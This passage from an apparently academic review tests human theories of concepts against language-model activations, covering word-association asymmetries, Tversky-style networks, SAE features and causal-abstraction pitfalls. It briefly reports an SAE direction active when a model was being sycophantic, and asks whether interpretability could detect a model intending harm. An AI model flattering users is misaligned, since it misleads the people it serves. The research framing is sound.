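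Examples in a prompt are easier to test because the model doesn't need retraining. A researcher could replace the activations of a category's examples with copies of their average, then let the model continue. A model that uses only the average should give the same answer as before. The test would work best on a category with two separate clumps, like the earlier category A with members at 0 and 10, against B with members at 4, 5 and 6. In the exemplar model, moving both members of A to 5 lowers the probability of assigning an item at 1 to A from 0.83 to 0.33. The model may never normally produce the average activation, so a drop could also mean that the replacement disrupted the model. As a control, the researcher could make the same replacement in a category whose examples are close together, where neither theory predicts much change.

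## Whether similarity in models behaves like a distance

Prototype and exemplar theories both measure similarity by distance, but Tversky thought that people's similarity judgments don't behave like distances. Distances between a network's activations always obey the metric axioms, so his objection can apply only to the network's outputs, such as the words it predicts or its ratings of how similar two countries are.

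### Word associations that run one way

Researchers first looked for the problem in word associations. In one large data set, about 6,000 people gave the first word that came to mind in response to cues from a list of 5,018. Griffiths, Steyvers and Tenenbaum (2007), in *Topics in Semantic Representation*, examined 45,063 associated pairs from it and found that in 86 per cent of them, one word was at least ten times more likely to prompt the other than the reverse. For example, "keg" makes people think of "beer", but "beer" seldom makes them think of "keg".

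They compared these data with latent semantic analysis, an older method that gives each word a vector based on which documents it appears in. It measures similarity by the cosine of the angle between two vectors. The cosine is the same whichever word comes first, so the method could not reproduce any of the asymmetries.

The figure of 86 per cent needs some care. In 79 per cent of the asymmetric pairs, the likelier answer was the more common word. Nematzadeh, Meylan and Griffiths (2017), in *Evaluating Vector-Space Models of Word Representation*, also counted only 7,096 pairs in the same data with answers in both directions. Most of the tenfold differences must therefore come from pairs with no answers in one direction, and such a pair counts as asymmetric even if answers in the other direction are rare.

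Nematzadeh and colleagues tested word2vec and GloVe, two methods for learning word vectors that were popular before transformers. Because cosines are symmetric, they turned the vectors into probabilities with a softmax:

$$P(b\mid a) = \frac{e^{\,a\cdot b}}{\sum_x e^{\,a\cdot x}}$$

These probabilities can differ by direction. Over the 7,096 pairs, the rank correlation between their asymmetries and those in the human data was 0.20 for word2vec and 0.48 for GloVe, in the versions trained on the most text.

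### How a symmetric space can give asymmetric answers

The softmax produces asymmetry because words have different competitors. Suppose "canary" scores 3 with "bird" and 0 with "sparrow" and "eagle", while "bird" scores 3 with all three. The score between "canary" and "bird" is the same in both directions, but

$$P(\text{bird}\mid\text{canary}) = \frac{e^3}{e^3+1+1}\approx 0.91, \qquad P(\text{canary}\mid\text{bird}) = \frac{e^3}{3e^3}\approx 0.33$$

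"Bird" has no serious rival as an answer to "canary", but "canary" has two equal rivals as an answer to "bird".

*In Defense of Spatial Models of Lexical Semantics* (Jones, Gruenenfelder and Recchia, 2011) reports a more extreme case in vectors learned from text. "Baby" was the 22nd most similar word to "stork", but "stork" was the 9,279th most similar word to "baby". Jones and colleagues argued that a theory needs both a space and a readout, which is a rule for turning positions in the space into similarity judgments. Their readout divided each cosine by the sum of the cosines for the closest competitors. With this readout, two of the three spaces predicted the direction of the human asymmetries about as well as word frequency did. The third, latent semantic analysis, did no better than chance. A readout can therefore produce asymmetric judgments from a symmetric space, but whether the asymmetries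 match people's depends on which parts of the space are crowded.

This kind of asymmetry has a simple form. Let s(a,b) be a symmetric score and Z<sub>a</sub> the sum of e<sup>s(a,x)</sup> over all the possible answers x to cue a. Then

$$\log P(b\mid a) - \log P(a\mid b) = \log Z_b - \log Z_a$$

so the whole asymmetry comes from one number per word, as in Nosofsky's account of bias. This leads to a test. For any three words, the scores and the Z's are the same whichever way round one goes, so

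$$P(b\mid a)\,P(c\mid b)\,P(a\mid c) = P(c\mid a)\,P(b\mid c)\,P(a\mid b)$$

A symmetric score followed by a softmax cannot produce probabilities that break this rule. But a model that obeys the rule could still represent items as either points or sets of features, because the contrast model, which compares sets of features, also reduces to a symmetric term plus one number per item when salience is additive.

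Transformers have no particular reason to obey the rule, because some of their scores are not symmetric to begin with. An attention head computes its queries and keys with different matrices:

$$q_a\cdot k_b = (W_Q h_a)\cdot(W_K h_b) = h_a^{\mathsf T} M h_b, \qquad M = W_Q^{\mathsf T}W_K$$

Only a symmetric M makes this score symmetric for all activations. If h<sub>a</sub> is (1, 0), h<sub>b</sub> is (0, 1), and M has a 2 in its top right corner and zeros elsewhere, then a's query scores 2 with b's key, and b's query scores 0 with a's key. However, an attention score only controls how much information one position takes from another, so its asymmetry doesn't show that the model's similarity judgments would be asymmetric.

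Using separate vectors for a word as cue and as answer seems to help with word associations. Zhang, Campbell and colleagues (2020), in *Circles are like Ellipses, or Ellipses are like Circles?*, used about 30,000 pairs from a newer set of associations. With one word2vec vector per word, the correlation with human asymmetries was 0.05. Word2vec also learns a separate context vector for each word, and using that for the answer and the ordinary vector for the cue raised the correlation to 0.27. GloVe reached 0.41, and the transformer BERT-large reached 0.49. The researchers suggest that queries and keys are one reason for BERT's score, but they did not test this. They also measured BERT differently, by hiding one word of a pair in Wikipedia paragraphs that contained both and averaging the probability BERT gave the hidden word, so its lead over GloVe may partly reflect the method.

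### Asteroids, belts and nurses

Word associations also seem to violate the triangle inequality. "Asteroid" makes people think of "belt", and "belt" makes them think of "buckle", but "asteroid" and "buckle" are almost unrelated. Griffiths and colleagues found many such triples, but Nematzadeh and colleagues found none in word2vec or GloVe, even with the softmax. In those models, whenever both links were strong, the remaining pair was also fairly similar.

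Jones and colleagues doubted that associations can test the inequality at all. It requires only that the distance between "asteroid" and "buckle" be no greater than the sum of the distances across the two links. If both links have a cosine of 0.71, an angle of about 45 degrees, "asteroid" and "buckle" can be at right angles, with a cosine of 0. If both links have a cosine of 0.9, the cosine between "asteroid" and "buckle" must be at least 0.62. Jones and colleagues also objected to treating every pair without a recorded answer as equally unrelated. When they used only the 80,212 triples in which all three associations occurred, stronger links were correlated with a stronger third association (a correlation of 0.42).

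The example is also less of a problem for a language model than for word2vec. Word2vec uses one vector for both meanings of "belt", but a language model can give the word different activations in "asteroid belt" and "belt buckle", so no single point has to be close to both "asteroid" and "buckle".

Analogies provide a stronger case. In a popular account, the relation between two words is the difference between their vectors, and two pairs of words are analogous if their differences are similar. "Queen" minus "king" plus "man" therefore gives a point near "woman". *Evaluating vector-space models of analogy* (Chen, Peterson and Griffiths, 2017) tested whether people's judgements of analogies obey the metric axioms.

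In a test of symmetry, about a thousand people saw one pair of words and then another, and rated how similar the two relations were on a scale from 1 to 7. Ratings differed significantly between the two orders for 77 of 500 comparisons, when chance would produce about 25. The average rating was 4.76 when "angry : smile" came before "exhausted : run", and 2.36 in the reverse order. People who see "angry : smile" first may think of something an angry person doesn't want to do, which also fits exhaustion and running. People who see "exhausted : run" first may think of running as the cause of exhaustion, which doesn't fit the other pair because smiling doesn't cause anger.

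To test the triangle inequality, the researchers wrote 12 sets of three pairs, such as "nurse : patient", "mother : baby" and "frog : tadpole". A mother looks after a baby as a nurse looks after a patient, and a baby grows into an adult as a tadpole grows into a frog, but nurses and patients are not much like frogs and tadpoles. On average, people rated the two good analogies 5.44 and 5.43 out of 7, and the third 2.99. Similarities computed from word2vec and GloVe did not show this pattern.

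As with Tversky's countries, the ratings alone can't prove a violation, because the scale's zero point is unknown. The better evidence is that word2vec and GloVe did not reproduce the pattern at all. Chen and colleagues conclude that better vectors could not solve the problem, which is true if people's judgements have to match one fixed distance between difference vectors. But "mother : baby" involves at least two relations, and a model that weights dimensions differently in each comparison could compare the pair by care in one and by growth in the other.

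### Repeating the country study on language models

Researchers can ask a language model for similarity ratings directly, as *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025) recommends. Some of these ratings look like distances. In *What is a Number, That a Large Language Model May Know It?* (2025), models including GPT-4o rated the similarity of whole numbers from 0 to 999. The researchers modelled the ratings with two distances: the difference between the numbers on a logarithmic scale, and the number of digits one has to change, add or remove to turn one number into the other. By the digit measure, 100 is one step from 900 but three steps from 99. A weighted sum of two distances is also a distance, so a model could use both and still obey the metric axioms. But a fit with two symmetric distances cannot show whether the ratings depend on the order of the two numbers.

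Uprety, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating Context Effects in Similarity Judgements in Large Language Models*, tested the effect of order by repeating Tversky and Gati's country study on eight models, including GPT-4, Mistral 7B and several versions of Llama. The models rated the similarity of 21 pairs of countries from 0 to 20, in both orders. The researchers tested each model with three wordings and four temperatures (a setting that controls how random a model's answers are), for a total of 96 combinations.

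They counted an effect as human-like if ratings were significantly higher when the less prominent country came first, and if the two orders did not differ significantly when one prompt asked about both. They assumed that people who saw both questions at once would give the same answer to each. They report that 9 of the 96 combinations met both criteria, although their table lists only 8.

This is weak evidence for a human-like effect. At the usual 5 per cent threshold, about five of the 96 combinations would pass the test of order by chance, and the smallest p-value in the table is 0.017. GPT-4 met both criteria at only one temperature, with the wording closest to the original study. Three of the eight listed combinations used the question "how similar are A and B?" Tversky's account predicts no asymmetry for that question, because it does not make either country the subject of the comparison.

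The study is also only weak evidence that the effect is absent. The effect was small even in people, so 21 pairs could easily be too few to detect it in a model. Nobody seems to have published a replication on current models.

A repeat could be much more precise. Models that reveal their output probabilities give a probability p(r) for every rating r, so a researcher can calculate the average rating exactly, without sampling noise:

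$$\bar r(a,b) = \sum_{r=0}^{20} r\,p(r\mid a,b)$$

The researcher would still have to separate prominence from word order. Models like Llama process text from left to right, so the activation for the second country can include information about the first, but not the reverse. Swapping the countries is therefore likely to make some difference for any pair. In people, the direction of the effect depends on which country is more prominent, and the effect should shrink when the question gives both countries the same role.

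### Networks that compute the contrast model

Doumbouya, Jurafsky and Manning (2025), in *Tversky Neural Networks*, took the opposite approach and built the contrast model into a network. The obstacle was that networks learn by making small changes to numbers, whereas an object either has a feature or does not. They solved this by treating an object as both a vector and a set. Each feature k is a learned vector u<sub>k</sub>, and the object with vector a has that feature if a·u<sub>k</sub> is positive. The size of a·u<sub>k</sub> is how strongly it has the feature. With A and B for the feature sets of the objects a and b, the parts of the contrast model become

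$$f(A\cap B) = \sum_{k \in A\cap B}\Psi(a\cdot u_k,\; b\cdot u_k), \qquad f(A-B) = \sum_{k \in A-B} a\cdot u_k$$

where Ψ combines the two strengths, for instance by taking their product or the smaller of them. In another version, f(A − B) counts features that both objects have but a has more strongly. Training adjusts the feature vectors along with θ, α and β.

In a Tversky layer, each category has a learned vector, which the researchers call a prototype. The category's score is the input's contrast-model similarity to that prototype, instead of the usual dot product.

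One such layer can compute XOR, a function of two binary inputs that is 1 when exactly one of them is 1. An ordinary linear layer can't, for the same reason that no line could separate the striped animals from the plain ones. To see how a Tversky layer does it, take the feature vectors (1, −2) and (−2, 1). The input (1, 0) has only the first feature, (0, 1) has only the second, and (0, 0) and (1, 1) have neither. Let the prototype for output 1 be (−1, −1), which has both features, and the prototype for output 0 be (1, 1), which has neither. With θ, α and β all equal to 1 and the product for Ψ, the similarities are

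| Input | Features | Similarity to prototype 1 | Similarity to prototype 0 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | none | −2 | 0 | 0 |
| (1, 0) | first | 0 | −1 | 1 |
| (0, 1) | second | 0 | −1 | 1 |
| (1, 1) | none | −2 | 0 | 0 |

Training did not find such solutions reliably. Even with the best combination of rules for shared and unshared features, only 53 per cent of runs learned XOR perfectly.

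Doumbouya and colleagues then replaced the last layer of ResNet-50, an image classifier, with a Tversky layer and tested it on photographs of North American birds. When they trained only the last layer and left the rest of the pretrained network unchanged, accuracy was 44.9 per cent with the Tversky layer and 36.0 per cent with a linear one. When they trained the whole pretrained network, the figures were 83.7 and 83.6 per cent. When they trained the network from random weights, they were 65.7 and 61.3 per cent.

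The gain was therefore largest where only the last layer could adapt. A Tversky layer has more parameters than a linear layer and can draw curved boundaries, so another nonlinear layer of the same size might have helped as much. The researchers did not test one in this experiment.

They also put Tversky layers into GPT-2 small and trained it on the Penn Treebank, a standard collection of English text. The scores below are perplexities, which measure how uncertain a model is about the next word, so lower is better. Some versions used the same vectors to represent words at the input and as prototypes for words at the output.

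| Starting weights | Same vectors for input and output? | Ordinary GPT-2 | Best Tversky version | Change in parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained | no | 34.85 | 32.31 | +7.7% |
| Pretrained | yes | 19.99 | 20.46 | +20.2% |
| Random | no | 134.06 | 117.59 | −28.5% |
| Random | yes | 136.04 | 125.86 | −34.8% |

With pretrained weights and shared vectors, the setting that gave the lowest perplexity overall, ordinary GPT-2 had lower perplexity than the Tversky version. Doumbouya and colleagues point out that the Tversky features still started from random values in this setting, while the ordinary output layer started from trained ones.

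The comparison also favours the Tversky networks because each of their scores is the best of dozens of versions with different numbers of features and different rules, while ordinary GPT-2 has one score per setting and no error bars. Many of the other versions did much worse. When the researchers also replaced layers inside the attention blocks of the pretrained model, the best perplexities were 90.39 without shared vectors and 63.55 with them.

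### What the trained layers reveal

The trained image networks gave α a higher value than β, so they penalised an image's unshared features more than a prototype's. Doumbouya and colleagues take this to agree with Tversky, who assumed that people concentrate on the subject of a comparison. But there is a simpler explanation. In the bird network, the penalty on the image's unshared features is

$$\alpha f(A-B) = \alpha f(A) - \alpha\sum_{k\in A\cap B} a\cdot u_k$$

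The term αf(A) is the same for every category, so it cannot affect which category the network chooses. The remaining term rewards features that the image shares with the prototype. A high α may therefore mean only that shared features are useful for classification. The network also always compares images with prototypes, never the reverse, so its task does not require a human-like asymmetry.

For handwritten digits, the researchers stored the layer's vectors as small pictures so that they could be viewed. The Tversky prototypes showed recognisable strokes, while the linear layer's weights looked like textures. The prototype for 7 had both a serif at the top left and a bar through the middle, although many people write a 7 without one or the other. It therefore looks more like a combination of all the features a 7 might have than an average or typical 7. The Tversky version was slightly less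 accurate than the linear one, at 98.7 per cent against 99.1.

These results show that a network can learn with the contrast model and sometimes benefit from it, but not that ordinary networks compare features, because the designers chose the rule. Ordinary networks don't strictly compare distances either, since a dot product is symmetric but violates minimality. For example, (1, 0) scores 1 with itself and 2 with (2, 0).

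### Whether SAE codes could be Tversky's features

An ordinary network may still contain features of the kind Tversky described. Doumbouya and colleagues' rule for when an object has a feature is the same as the rule for when an entry is active in a ReLU SAE, except that the SAE adds a constant. The code z(a) could therefore provide both a set of features for the item a and the salience of each. Zhang, Lin and colleagues already represent inputs as sets of active entries in the concept lattice they built from SAEs, but they don't use how active each entry is.

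There is a precedent in Griffiths and colleagues' alternative to latent semantic analysis, a topic model. It learns groups of words that tend to occur in the same documents, and the groups in which a word is common act as its features. The probability of answering b to the cue a is

$$P(b\mid a) = \sum_t P(b\mid t)\,P(t\mid a)$$

where t runs over the topics. They proved that this corresponds to one of Tversky's models. It predicted the direction of 79.8 per cent of the asymmetric pairs, but word frequency alone predicted 79.4 per cent, and the difference was not significant. Anyone who tests SAE codes in the same way should therefore check that they do better than frequency.

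The simplest way to apply the contrast model to codes is to count the smaller of two activities as shared and any excess as unshared. With [x]<sub>+</sub> for x if it is positive and 0 otherwise,

$$S(a,b) = \theta\sum_i \min(z_i(a),z_i(b)) - \alpha\sum_i [z_i(a)-z_i(b)]_+ - \beta\sum_i [z_i(b)-z_i(a)]_+$$

Let T(a) be the total activity in a's code and D(a,b) the city-block distance between the two codes. The formula then becomes

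$$S(a,b) = -\frac{\theta+\alpha+\beta}{2}\,D(a,b) + \frac{\theta-\alpha+\beta}{2}\,T(a) + \frac{\theta+\alpha-\beta}{2}\,T(b)$$

So the contrast model differs from a distance between codes only in the total activity of each item, and the predicted asymmetry is

$$S(a,b)-S(b,a) = (\alpha-\beta)\,\big[T(b)-T(a)\big]$$

A researcher could collect a model's similarity ratings for many pairs in both orders and check whether the gap between the two ratings grows with the difference in total activity between the two items' codes. If China's code is more active than North Korea's, the model should rate North Korea as more similar to China than China to North Korea. The analysis should also include the word frequency of each country's name, because it could affect both the codes and the ratings.

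Correlations would still leave open whether the model uses these features to judge similarity. To test that, the researcher could borrow Gati and Tversky's idea of giving two faces the same hat. Adding the same dictionary direction to the activations for two countries leaves the straight-line distance between them unchanged, because the addition cancels:

$$(h_a + cD_i) - (h_b + cD_i) = h_a - h_b$$

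If the model's similarity rating rises, the rating doesn't depend on that distance alone. The cosine between the two activations usually rises too, so the researcher would need to compare the result with the effect of other directions that raise the cosine by the same amount but don't correspond to any feature.

Adding a feature to only one country would test the weights α and β. If the model follows the contrast model with α larger than β, a new unshared feature should lower similarity more when it belongs to the subject of the question than when it belongs to the other country. The difference should reverse when the countries swap places in the question, and disappear when they have equal roles in it. A single SAE entry may be too small a unit, since Bhalla and colleagues found that Llama's concepts were often spread over many entries. The researcher might have to add a group of entries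 that tend to be active together, and repeat the test with separately trained SAEs to check that the result doesn't depend on one dictionary.

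## Whether a human theory of concepts should define the target

In most tests so far, researchers took a theory of human concepts and looked for the structure it describes in a model. Having a body and a limited memory constrains the concepts people form. A language model doesn't have these constraints, so its concepts need not take any form that psychologists have thought of.

### Reasons to start from people

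One practical reason to start from human theories is that interpretability, as Chalmers (2025) defines it in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, means explaining what AI systems do in terms a human can understand. A model's weights determine its behaviour, but nobody can understand a full list of them, whereas people can understand a typical case or a region with named dimensions. But this is an argument about how to present a finding. A researcher could look for concepts in whatever form the model has, translate them afterwards, and know what the translation left out.

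Similar learners may also arrive at similar formats. Warglien and Gärdenfors explained how two people with different spaces can settle on a shared meaning, and a model that predicts human text has to use words roughly as people do. *Xeno-Interpretability* (Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues, 2026) reviews the evidence that models converge. Huh and colleagues proposed that models approach one shared representation of the world as they become more capable, even if they are trained differently. When other researchers corrected for model size, the evidence for overall convergence became much weaker, but the models still represented the same items as close neighbours. This local similarity is compatible with all four theories.

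The need to communicate can also make models less like people. Pierucci and colleagues describe an experiment in which agents first learned human language and then earned rewards for a task that did not depend on it. Their messages remained useful to each other but drifted away from ordinary language. So the need to communicate may keep a model's concepts close to ours only while it communicates with people.

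Piantadosi, Muller and colleagues (2024), in *Why concepts are (probably) vectors*, argue that people and networks already share a format. On their account, a human concept is a point in a space with perhaps thousands or millions of dimensions, and people project it into a different, smaller space for each task, such as judging similarity or giving a definition. What a vector means depends on what the system does with it. They compare this to a computer that stores fractions as pairs of whole numbers and follows the rules

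$$(a,b)+(c,d) = (ad+cb,\; bd), \qquad (a,b)\times(c,d) = (ac,\; bd)$$

The rules make the first number of each pair the numerator. Nothing in the pair itself does.

This is an attractive account of how one system could show typicality effects and reason with definitions. But it gives no reason to prefer any of the four theories, because vectors can implement all of them. Piantadosi and colleagues note that vectors can even encode trees, logic and computer programs. Activations are also vectors by design, so finding vectors in a network doesn't confirm this account or any of the four theories.

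### Concepts with no human counterpart

Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, start from the premise that people and machines divide up the world differently. Their best evidence is that Schut and colleagues extracted concepts from the chess program AlphaZero that went beyond what strong players knew, and taught them to four top grandmasters. Hewitt and colleagues recommend giving such concepts new names. They suggest that a researcher who finds a unit that tracks sentiment call it something like "sentiment-M", as a reminder that it probably differs from what people mean by sentiment.

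Hewitt and colleagues also tried teaching a language model new words by training only the vector for each word and leaving the model's weights unchanged. One such word stood for the model's notion of a good response, and its effect on the answers helped them see what the model treats as good. This gives people a way to refer to a machine's concept, though Hewitt and colleagues acknowledge that being able to refer to a concept doesn't mean understanding it.

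They expect the gap to persist as models improve, because a system that surpasses people will by definition do things people don't yet know how to do. The chess result qualifies this a little, since the grandmasters could learn the concepts once someone had isolated them.

Pierucci and colleagues consider a more extreme possibility, that a model uses "xeno-representations", distinctions for which no adequate human concept exists. Part of their argument is that if a layer can be in N states, there are 2<sup>N</sup> ways to divide those states into two groups. With only 300 states, that is about 2 × 10<sup>90</sup> ways, far more than anyone could describe.

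They accept that nearly all these divisions are arbitrary and that no model would use them. The same calculation applies to people. The 330 samples of the World Color Survey allow 2<sup>330</sup> colour categories, but each language uses only a handful, and many of these are similar across languages. We can therefore infer very little about which concepts a learner will have from the number that are possible.

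Pierucci and colleagues' argument about how researchers search is more convincing. Probes need labels that people supply, and researchers usually judge an SAE by whether they can name its entries, so the field would tend to find familiar concepts whatever models contained. Some evidence suggests that it has missed unfamiliar ones. The dimensions that Mahner and colleagues found in only one image model were as important to that model as the shared ones, but mostly made no sense to people, though some may be mixtures of ordinary concepts. Pierucci and colleagues' own examples are all hypothetical. One is a feature that responds to a deceptive promise, a deceptive cadence in music and a late branch in a computer program.

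These arguments count more against human labels than against human formats. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, distinguish the vehicle of a representation, the thing inside the system, from its content, what it represents. The four theories describe vehicles. A chess concept that nobody has named could still be a convex region of positions or a set of remembered games, and a researcher could test for either without having a name for the concept. An unfamiliar format would be a bigger problem. Pierucci and colleagues imagine a structure that is spread over several layers and not visible in any one of them. Searching a single layer for any of the four formats would miss it.

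### Several formats at once

The philosopher Edouard Machery argued in *Doing without Concepts* (2009) that psychologists should stop looking for a single format for concepts. On his view, a person typically has a prototype of dogs, a set of remembered dogs and a small theory of dogs, and uses them in different tasks. Because the three have so little in common, he thought psychologists should drop the word "concept".

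Something similar could be true of models. Llama represents temperatures along a line and days of the week on a circle, and GPT-2 treats rare contexts more like the rest of their group than it does common ones. Chan and colleagues' small transformers generalised in one way from examples in the prompt and in another from examples learned in training. A language model could compare a new bird with individual examples when its prompt contains them, and with something like a summary when it has only its training.

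Piantadosi and colleagues explain the same variety differently, with one stored vector producing different behaviour through different readouts. The two explanations lead to different predictions about a model. If a single vector for DOG serves every task, changing it should affect similarity ratings, feature lists and definitions together, whereas if the model stores several things about dogs, a researcher should be able to change one without affecting the others.

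Steele, Wen and Han (2026) provide a hint of separate storage in *One mechanism for many mental spaces*. They gave a language model a rule for sorting things by colour, and found that one part of an activation controlled what the model inferred from the colour and another controlled the colour it reported. But they tested a single property in short artificial texts, so this is only indirect evidence about concepts such as DOG.

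Williams and colleagues defend another kind of pluralism, questioning whether a network has one true set of units. A biologist can study an organ or its cells, and neither is the only correct level. SAEs of different sizes often split the same concept into different numbers of entries, and researchers tend to see this as a failure to find the true units. Williams and colleagues would instead judge a way of dividing up a network by how well it supports explanation, prediction and intervention.

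That standard still allows a format to be wrong. If describing BIRD as an average wrongly predicts what happens when a researcher removes a bird, the description fails the pluralist's own test. But a pluralist can explain away any failure by saying that the concept must have another format. To avoid this, the researcher has to predict, before testing, which concepts or tasks will go with which format.

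The list of four formats may also be too short. In *What Machine Learning Tells Us About the Mathematical Structure of Concepts*, Otsuka (2024) sorts theories from philosophy, cognitive science and machine learning into four mathematical approaches, only one of which is based on similarity.

### What theories of single concepts leave out

Gregory Murphy and Douglas Medin argued in 1985 that similarity can't explain why a category is coherent. A plum and a lawnmower have endless properties in common, such as weighing less than 10,000 kilograms, so something else has to determine which properties count. They thought it was people's theories about how the world works. For example, people may conclude that a party guest who jumps into a swimming pool fully clothed is drunk because that would explain the behaviour, even though nobody would list jumping into pools as a feature of drunk people.

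Defenders of all four accounts could reply that a theory sets the weights. Gärdenfors's domains, the exemplar model's dimensions and Tversky's features all have weights that can change with the task, and somebody who knows about inheritance would give more weight to an animal's parents than to its looks. This is plausible, but then the theory provides much of the explanation, and none of the four accounts describes the theory. Piantadosi and colleagues suggest that language models learn networks of terms whose meanings depend on one another, as they do in a theory. A researcher could look for this by telling a model that a dog has had surgery to look like a raccoon. If the model has something like a theory of animals, the information about surgery should make the animal's looks count for less when the model classifies it.

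Chalmers objects that concepts alone don't explain behaviour, even with the right weights. If KILL and HUMANS are both active in a model, it could be representing "kill humans" or "don't kill humans". A researcher therefore needs to find propositions, which combine concepts into something that can be true or false. Propositions aren't enough either, because a model can represent a war as something that has happened or as something to bring about. Chalmers uses the term "attitudes" for these relations to a proposition, and hopes researchers will eventually be able to log a model's important attitudes as it works.

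Current tools are a long way from this. An SAE for Claude 3 Sonnet found directions for millions of apparent concepts, but a list of active directions doesn't show how the concepts combine. Chalmers adds that some directions may not represent concepts. One was active when the model was being sycophantic, and a model can be sycophantic without having the concept SYCOPHANCY.

The third missing element is the role that each concept plays, which is all that distinguishes "the actor will see the chef" from "the chef will see the actor". In Zhang and McCoy's account of how a model binds items to roles, each concept, or filler, has a vector f and each role a vector r. The model multiplies each pair together and adds up the results:

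$$h = \sum_i f_i \otimes r_i = \sum_i f_i r_i^{\mathsf T}$$

Suppose the role vectors are (1, 0) for the subject and (0, 1) for the object. For the two nouns, h is then a table whose first column is the vector for "actor" and whose second is the vector for "chef". Swapping the nouns swaps the columns. Multiplying h by (1, 0) gives the first column, so the model can recover the subject.

Zhang and McCoy fitted a version of this formula, with an added linear map, to several networks. In small networks that copied or reversed sequences, it explained about 94 per cent of the variation in the activations. With the formula's approximations in place of the real activations, these networks still gave the right output 99.97 per cent of the time. For sentences in three language models with 8 to 20 billion parameters, the formula explained over 60 per cent of the variation, so the activations could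 contain a good deal of other structure. The sentences also all had the same form, and the researchers specified the roles themselves.

If the formula is even roughly right, it creates a problem for someone looking for one region or average for ACTOR. The overlap between the same filler in two roles is

$$\langle f r_1^{\mathsf T},\; f r_2^{\mathsf T}\rangle = \|f\|^2\,(r_1\cdot r_2)$$

which is zero when the role vectors are perpendicular. The part of the activation for an actor who sees would then have nothing in common with the part for an actor whom someone else sees. An average over both kinds of sentence would mix the two, and might resemble neither.

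The formula also suggests an answer. Within a single role, the distance between two fillers f and g is

$$\|f r^{\mathsf T} - g r^{\mathsf T}\| = \|f-g\|\,\|r\|$$

so every distance keeps its proportions. A researcher who first separates the fillers from their roles can then ask whether ACTOR is a region, an average, a set of cases or a set of features. Theories of roles and theories of format therefore answer different questions, and a method may need both.

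Chalmers describes work by Feng and colleagues as a partial step from concepts to propositions. They trained one probe to find names, another to find countries, and a third to match the two, in order to recover facts such as that Greg lives in Italy. Steele and colleagues found that language models also represent the context in which a fact holds. Given text saying that a cup is blue in reality and green in a painting, a model seemed to store the colours separately from a marker for which context to read. The marker occupied at most four dimensions, and one trained on a single kind of context, such as a character's belief, also worked for others, such as fiction or the past.

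Such a marker shows that a model can represent what someone else believes, but it doesn't show what the model itself believes or aims at. The four theories don't help with this either. Finding the format of the concept HARM is therefore at most a first step toward learning whether a model intends harm.

### Anderson's argument about behaviour

In the 1970s psychologists disagreed about whether people store mental images as something like pictures or as something like sentences. Anderson (1978), in *The Status of Arguments Concerning Representations for Mental Imagery*, argued that behaviour could not settle the matter. Suppose that one theory turns a stimulus x into a representation e(x), and that a readout r turns this into a response. Take any function f that converts the representation into another form and has an inverse. A rival theory can store f(e(x)) and use a readout that undoes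 the conversion first:

$$r\big(f^{-1}(f(e(x)))\big) = r(e(x))$$

The two theories predict the same response to every stimulus. Barsalou's later argument about exemplars and abstractions rests on the same idea.

Hayes-Roth (1978), in *Distinguishing theories of representation*, replied that Anderson's theorem did not support this conclusion. One mistake Hayes-Roth listed was the assumption that an invertible function connects the two representations. This objection matters for concepts because one can calculate an average from a set of remembered birds but can't recover the birds from the average. A person who keeps only the average therefore can't imitate every pattern that the remembered birds would produce, although a person who remembers the birds can still imitate one who keeps only the average.

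Two theories that fit the same data may not be equally believable. If one needs a strange and complicated readout to match the other's predictions, that is a reason to doubt it, though not proof that it is wrong.

### What access to a network settles

Anderson allowed that physiological data might settle the question. A neural network provides far better data than any brain, because researchers can record every activation and weight and change any of them. A network's readout is also a fixed set of weights, so nobody can invent a new one to make a theory fit, which removes part of the difficulty. But how to translate activations into concepts is still an open question, and a version of Anderson's problem applies to it.

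Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, showed how serious it is. They examined causal abstraction, a method for testing whether a network carries out a particular algorithm. The researcher chooses a variable in the algorithm and trains an invertible map φ that is supposed to put this variable in one part of the translated activation. To test the map, the researcher takes that part from a second input, puts it into the first, and translates back:

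$$h' = \varphi^{-1}\big(\text{the variable's part of } \varphi(h_2) \text{ with the rest of } \varphi(h_1)\big)$$

If the network then produces the output that the algorithm would give after the same swap, the test counts as a success.

Sutter and colleagues tested language models of up to 410 million parameters. One task used sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the right answer is "Juana". The variable recorded whether the giver was named first or second, so swapping its value should make the model answer with the other name. With a flexible nonlinear map, the test succeeded every time, even on models with random weights, which can't do the task.

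A powerful enough map can compute the algorithm's answer itself. If different inputs always produce different activations, each activation identifies the whole input, so the map can compute the answer from the activation and then select an activation that makes the network give that answer. Sutter and colleagues proved that, under five assumptions, such a map exists for any algorithm and any network. One assumption is that the network can do the task, so the proof doesn't cover random networks, but the experiments show that the problem extends to them.

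The same freedom would make a test of the four formats meaningless. Suppose robins are at (−1, 0), penguins at (1, 0) and bats at (0, 0). BIRD isn't convex, because the bats lie halfway between the two kinds of bird. Now translate every activation by the rule

$$(x, y) \mapsto (x,\; y + x^2)$$

which one can undo by subtracting x². The robins move to (−1, 1), the penguins to (1, 1), and the bats stay at (0, 0). The point halfway between the birds is now (0, 1), where there is no bat, and the counterexample has disappeared. In two or more dimensions, a smooth invertible map can move any finite set of points into any arrangement, so a researcher could make the same activations fit a region, an average or scattered cases.

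Linear maps are much less likely to solve the task themselves. In the largest model, their success rose during training roughly as the model learned the task, whereas a nonlinear map with eight layers was nearly perfect throughout. Sutter and colleagues found this suggestive of linear representations in the model but could not formally justify that inference. Linear maps also sometimes scored higher than the model's accuracy, so they too may have done part of the task's computation.

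There is little evidence that researchers need nonlinear maps for language models, though this could change. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) reports small networks that store sequences in a clearly nonlinear way, but no known case of a pretrained large language model that represents a causal variable nonlinearly. When a model represents the weekdays as a circle, a linear map can still find the plane that contains the circle, so this isn't a counterexample.

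Even among linear maps, the right restriction depends on the format being tested. Stretching one axis preserves convexity, but it can change which prototype or remembered case is nearest, so tests of prototype and exemplar theories need a fixed distance measure. Tests of feature sets also need fixed axes. If each coordinate stands for one feature, rotating the axes preserves every distance but can change which coordinates are positive, and therefore which features an item has.

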